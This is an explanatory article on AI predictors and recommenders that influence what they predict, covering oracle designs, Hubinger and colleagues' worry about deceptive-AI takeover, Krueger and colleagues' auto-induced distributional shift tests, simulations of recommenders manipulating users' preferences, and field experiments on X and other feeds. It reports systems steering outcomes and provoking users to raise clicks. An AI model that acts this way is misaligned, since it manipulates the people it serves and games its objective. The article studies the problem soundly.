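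Hubinger and colleagues considered a similar approach for language models, asking for predictions about a world where nobody looks at the model's output. People rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so the model might infer that something strange had happened in that world, such as a takeover by a deceptive AI. Committing in advance to ignore the output whenever a random number generator said to would help, because it would provide an ordinary explanation for ignoring the model. But other predictors might still anticipate the model's output and act on it. Hubinger and colleagues concluded that the request would probably have to specify a world with no powerful AI systems.

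They also discuss asking only about the past, which no forecast can change. One option is to ask only about the period between the end of the training data and the creation of the model, which leaves little to ask about. Another is to ask about an altered past, such as one in which AI was never developed, but then the model has to disregard evidence of what actually happened. The most direct solution would be a model that never takes its own influence into account, a property they call consequence-blindness. They don't know whether ordinary training would produce it, and a forecast can affect its outcome in so many ways that the property is hard even to define.

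Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits how much information an answer can convey. An oracle that can only pick one of eight prepared answers transmits at most 3 bits, too few for a persuasive essay. This limit wouldn't prevent the steering in the bank example, though, because a choice between "run" and "no run" carries just 1 bit and could still empty the bank.

Hiding answers also suits some systems much better than others. A contributor to the online discussion *problems with counterfactual oracles* doubts that adding this feature to other AI designs would make them safer or less manipulative. Developers can hide a forecast of next month's rainfall and still measure the rain, but they can't hide a video recommendation and still measure how the user responded to it.

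## Tests and field evidence on predictors that influence what they predict

A recommender scored on predicting clicks can raise its score by changing its audience so that their clicks are easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built small tests to find out which training procedures lead a system to change its audience. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean any change in a system's input data that the system causes.

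Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if the training procedure wouldn't lead the learner to act on it, even with unlimited practice. They worry that developers might depend on an incentive staying hidden without knowing it exists, and then expose it by changing the training procedure for an unrelated reason.

### Two small tests

In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other loses all its randomness at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, guessing zero for both gives a total expected squared error of 2 per step. Guessing just over 0.5 for one number raises its error from 1 to 1.25 but lowers the other's from 1 to zero, so the total drops to 1.25. A learner that does this is steering, because it accepts a worse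 forecast now to make the next one easier.

In the other test, the learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. It earns the following rewards.

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating at the current step but lowers the next step's reward by 1. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues trained the learner to maximize only its current reward, so it should defect. If it mostly cooperates, it is giving up reward now to improve its future inputs, and it fails the test.

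Learners trained in the ordinary way almost always passed both tests. Many failed when the researchers added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth, then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still adjusted itself using only the current step, but learners that had made their own future easier scored better, so the copying spread their behavior. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent copying.

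Some learners cooperated even when the program selected them on a single step's reward. According to the researchers, this happens because a learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated one step earlier, so cooperators tend to receive the higher rewards. A lone defector among cooperators earns 0.5 once, then −0.5 at each step after that, and becomes a candidate for replacement.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, sometimes failed without any selection, cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. The behavior persisted in longer runs of 50,000 steps. Whenever the learner's estimate for defecting rose above its estimate for cooperating, it began to defect repeatedly. The first defection earned a reward of 0.5 and the rest earned −0.5, so the estimate for defecting soon fell again. The learner kept cooperating only when the researchers gave it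 an initial memory of defecting for a reward of −0.5 and started it just after a cooperative move. Otherwise, it always learned to defect.

A learner set up to optimize only the current step therefore won't necessarily ignore later effects. The procedure that selects which learners survive can reward those effects, and even a simple learner can fail to separate the results of its current action from those of its previous one.

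### Swapping the learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. With ten learners and ten copies of the environment, for example, each learner moves to the next copy after every step. The benefit of a learner's cooperation then goes to the rival that arrives next, so selection no longer favors cooperating.

Context swapping brought steering close to the level of ordinary training in both tests. The main exception was a population of ten with selection at every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With Q-learning, no run settled into mostly cooperating.

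The researchers then tried a simulated news service with ten types of users and ten types of articles. At each step, a user arrives, and the recommender predicts which article the user will click and puts an article at the top of the page. Users of that type then become more interested in that kind of article. They also become more likely to return if the article already suited them, and less likely if it didn't. These rules imitate two psychological effects: repetition makes a claim more believable, and people choose sources they agree with.

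Under these rules, any recommender changes its audience. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of user. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with population-based training, which selected recommenders for prediction accuracy every ten steps, and 20 trials without it. Each trial had 20 recommenders. With selection, accuracy rose faster, the audience changed faster, and users' interests changed more overall.

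The researchers compared recommenders with the same accuracy because a recommender that learns quickly will also influence its users quickly, so faster change alone would be weak evidence of steering. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders trained with selection had caused more change than those trained without it, but at low accuracy they had caused less. The overall pattern held as long as all user types were about equally common at the start and the makeup of the audience changed faster than users' interests.

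Context swapping didn't work here. The audiences drifted apart, so moving a recommender to another copy gave it users who needed different recommendations. Swapping made learning harder for ordinary recommenders and had little effect on how much the audience changed under population-based training. This is a serious limitation because a remedy for real platforms would have to work for audiences that differ.

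### Simulated users whose preferences change

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied recommenders trained to maximize engagement, the value users get from the items they choose. They represented each user's preference as a direction on a circle. Users with preferences near 80 degrees chose quite randomly, while those near 270 degrees chose much more consistently. If a user picks between an item that matches their preference perfectly and one that doesn't match it at all, the formula for users' choices gives the matching item a 73% chance at 80 degrees and a 98% chance at 270. The uncertainty about the choice falls from 0.84 bits to 0.13.

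The users also expected future feeds to resemble the current one, and tended to adopt preferences that such feeds would satisfy. The researchers started the users at around 130 degrees and compared a myopic recommender, which maximizes immediate engagement, with one trained by reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over the whole interaction. They also trained versions of both with a penalty for changing users' preferences.

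The table gives total engagement and two checks on the same choices. The first check scores the chosen items by the preferences users had at the start, and the second by the preferences they would have developed if they had seen random recommendations.

| Recommender | Engagement | By starting preferences | By random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
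| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by pushing users' preferences into a narrow region. Judged by their original preferences, the items users ended up choosing had slightly negative value. The myopic recommender pushed users the same way, though less strongly, so considering only immediate engagement didn't prevent the shift. The penalty largely prevented it, but engagement under the long-term recommender fell by 30%, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slight.

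Developers can't observe real users' preferences, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from past choices and to predict how a new recommender would change them. The model overestimated how well the long-term recommender's choices matched users' starting preferences, giving a score of 1.28 when the true score was −0.08. But it still rated the penalized version as better overall, so such a model might help developers identify a harmful recommender before anyone uses it.

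The simulation shows that a recommender can find and use an incentive to change people, but it can't show how strong that incentive is on a real platform. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on the incentive. They made some preferences less random to demonstrate the value of predictable users, and they let users drift towards whatever the feed made convenient. Separating the effects of these two choices would take another version in which all preferences were equally random.

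Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, assumed instead that seeing articles from the opposing political side makes people more partisan. Their recommender makes 30 recommendations to each simulated user, choosing from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, and earns a reward for each click. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking a centrist or right-wing one. Each right-wing article shown to this user raises their chance of clicking left-wing articles later, up to 75%.

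The recommender learned to exploit this. For a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what the user liked. It then showed mostly right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked, before switching to mostly left-wing ones for the second half. It did the reverse for right-wing users. The centrist user's preferences didn't respond to the recommendations, and the recommender showed this user what they already liked. It also used the strategy on four kinds of users that weren't in the training.

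A simple rule earned similar rewards without provoking users. It recommended at random for the first third of the session, then kept to the most successful source. Yet the learning algorithm learned to provoke users each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it. A developer who looked only at total clicks would have had little reason to prefer either strategy and would have seen no sign that anything was wrong.

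These users became more likely to click, but their clicks became only slightly more predictable. A 40% chance of a click carries 0.97 bits of uncertainty, and a 75% chance carries 0.81. The left-wing user's response to a right-wing article was the easiest to predict, at 0.47 bits, because the user nearly always ignored it. A recommender rewarded only for predictability would therefore keep showing this user articles they didn't want. The experiment demonstrates manipulation to increase clicks, which has little to do with predictability.

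Kasirzadeh and Evans propose distinguishing manipulation from incidental influence by asking whether the recommender behaves differently from one trained the same way in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences. Researchers can create that world in a simulation and run the training again, but on a live platform the comparison has to be indirect because nobody can stop recommendations from influencing real users.

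### Russell's claim about real platforms

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of Carroll's coauthors, has argued that something like this already happens. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he claims that an algorithm that maximizes clicks will learn to change users' preferences to make them more predictable, because it can then show users items they are likely to click. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so making users more extreme would help the algorithm get clicks. *Social media*, an article in the technology magazine *Computing*, reports that he made the argument again in his BBC Reith Lectures, comparing the algorithm to any rational agent that learns to alter its environment for reward.

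A recommender can get more clicks by making a user's preferences more predictable. Suppose a user wants politics on half of their visits and sport on the other half, and clicks only if the top item matches. A recommender that can't distinguish the two kinds of visit gets a click half the time. If the user comes to want politics on every visit, the recommender can get a click every time by showing politics. But a user who never clicks is equally predictable and earns the platform nothing, so the incentive is to make users click reliably rather than to make them predictable in general.

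The claim is true of a particular platform only if its training responds to how recommendations change users later on. Training a system only to predict the clicks in past records wouldn't meet this condition, but developers can also use such records to build simulated users. When Carroll and colleagues trained a long-term recommender on users simulated this way, it still learned to shift preferences, and its choices scored −1.24 when judged by users' starting preferences. The condition is realistic, since Kasirzadeh and Evans cite Facebook as a company that has begun to use reinforcement learning in recommendation, but this alone doesn't show that a deployed system has learned to change its users. Extreme users' clicks would also have to be more predictable, which is an empirical question. Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative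 influence on preferences occurs in practice.

### Experiments on real feeds

Researchers can now change what people see on social media without the platforms' help. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used a setting on X, formerly Twitter, that let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample included 4,965 people.

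Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved users' views on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. Switching the other way had no significant effect on political attitudes. Engagement fell by 0.06 standard deviations, but this wasn't significant at the 5% level. Neither switch significantly changed party identification or affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the opposing one.

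Switching the algorithm off had no effect, and a small sample doesn't explain this, because that comparison included 3,759 people, while the comparison for switching it on included only 1,206. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm has lasting effects. Among users who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed conservative accounts by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't switch. People kept following such accounts after the algorithm was off. However, users who started on the algorithmic feed and those who started on the chronological feed had chosen their feeds before the experiment, so differences between these groups could also explain some of the asymmetry.

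This is good evidence that a real ranking system can change its own future inputs, because the accounts people follow affect what they see and click next. Gauthier and colleagues measured engagement, political attitudes and followed accounts, but not whether people's clicks became easier to predict. We can't infer that from a political shift to the right, which could make a person's choices more predictable, less predictable or neither.

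*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternatives to the rankings used by Facebook, Reddit and X. A browser extension changed the posts that 9,386 people saw on these platforms on their computers for six months, starting before the 2024 American election. The researchers randomly assigned people to their usual feeds or to one of the alternatives. Two alternatives promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. A third added news from credible sources with varied politics. The other two replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes or appealed to both parties.

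Taken together, the alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The effect was 0.044 standard deviations for added news and 0.042 for the version that also demoted hostile posts, but it wasn't significant for any of the other three individually. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, but time on X rose by 0.32. People also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. The researchers found no effects on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence.

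The polarization result is modest and somewhat uncertain. Stray and colleagues preregistered ten main outcomes, and if none of ten independent outcomes had changed, there would be a 40% chance of at least one passing the usual 5% threshold. But all five alternatives moved polarization in the same direction, and a shorter experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues found a similar reduction of 2.1 points. The larger experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election found no effect on polarization from restoring chronological feeds, removing reshared posts, showing less content from like-minded sources or removing political advertisements.

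The rise in time spent on X also suggests that its ranking system was well short of the perfect optimizer assumed in the simplest version of Russell's argument. If the system had already found the best way to hold people's attention, including by changing them, outsiders shouldn't have been able to increase people's use of the platform by promoting calmer posts. This doesn't rule out manipulation, since a platform may have goals other than time spent.

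*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) comes closer to the political part of the claim. It reports a controlled experiment in which combining personalized rankings with rewards for engagement increased polarization and the consumption of ideologically extreme content. This supports the idea that engagement-based ranking can favor extremes, but such a ranking can do so by promoting whatever is popular with each group, without looking for predictable users.

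Even a clear effect of a feed can be hard to trace to its algorithm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* argues that many problems blamed on either algorithms or human nature come from the two together, as users and the people who post content adapt to each other and to the platform. Stray and colleagues note that an experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand people can't capture this adaptation, because the politicians and journalists whose posts fill the feeds have no reason to adjust. A platform-wide change could therefore have much larger or different effects.

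### How far a ranking can move people

*Performative Power* (2022) proposes a measure of how much a platform can influence its users. It is roughly the largest average change in users' behavior that the firm could cause by changing its predictions or rankings. Nobody can test every possible ranking, but the effect of any one change gives a minimum, since the firm could cause at least that much change.

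The paper applies this to a 2015 study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam. An advertisement in the second position received about 23 clicks per 1,000 searches. Moving it to the first position added 4.8 clicks, so the firm that ran the search engine could raise an advertiser's clicks by 21% with that change alone. The original study was observational, so the estimate depends on how well the study separated the effect of position from the tendency of better advertisements to appear higher.

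In this case, a higher ranking makes clicks harder to predict. Each response carries about 0.16 bits of uncertainty at 23 clicks per 1,000 searches, and about 0.18 bits at 28 clicks. A system scored only on forecasting clicks would score better by putting the advertisement where nobody looks. A system needs influence over users to steer them, but measuring that influence doesn't show the direction in which it would steer them.

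### What it would take to measure predictability

A direct test of Russell's claim would have to show everyone the same random selection of items before and after they use a feed, and measure how well a model predicts their choices each time. Clicks on the feed itself can become easier to predict even if the person hasn't changed. For example, if someone chooses at random between football and cooking videos when both are available, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the choice. If the feed shows only football and the person always watches it, the uncertainty is zero.

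They would also need to compare two recommenders that differ only in whether training responds to their influence on users. Krueger and colleagues made this comparison in simulation by adding or removing population-based training, but none of these field experiments made it. Gauthier and colleagues compared X's algorithm with no algorithm, so their results combine all of the algorithm's effects. Stray and colleagues compared rankings meant to reduce polarization or, in one case, to increase news knowledge.

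The tools for a real test mostly exist. Stray and colleagues' extension controlled what people saw for months and recorded 196 million items and 84 million reactions, such as likes and shares. Researchers could use such an extension to run their own recommenders and check whether users became more predictable. The harder problem is ethical, because one of the two recommenders would have to be free to learn to manipulate participants.
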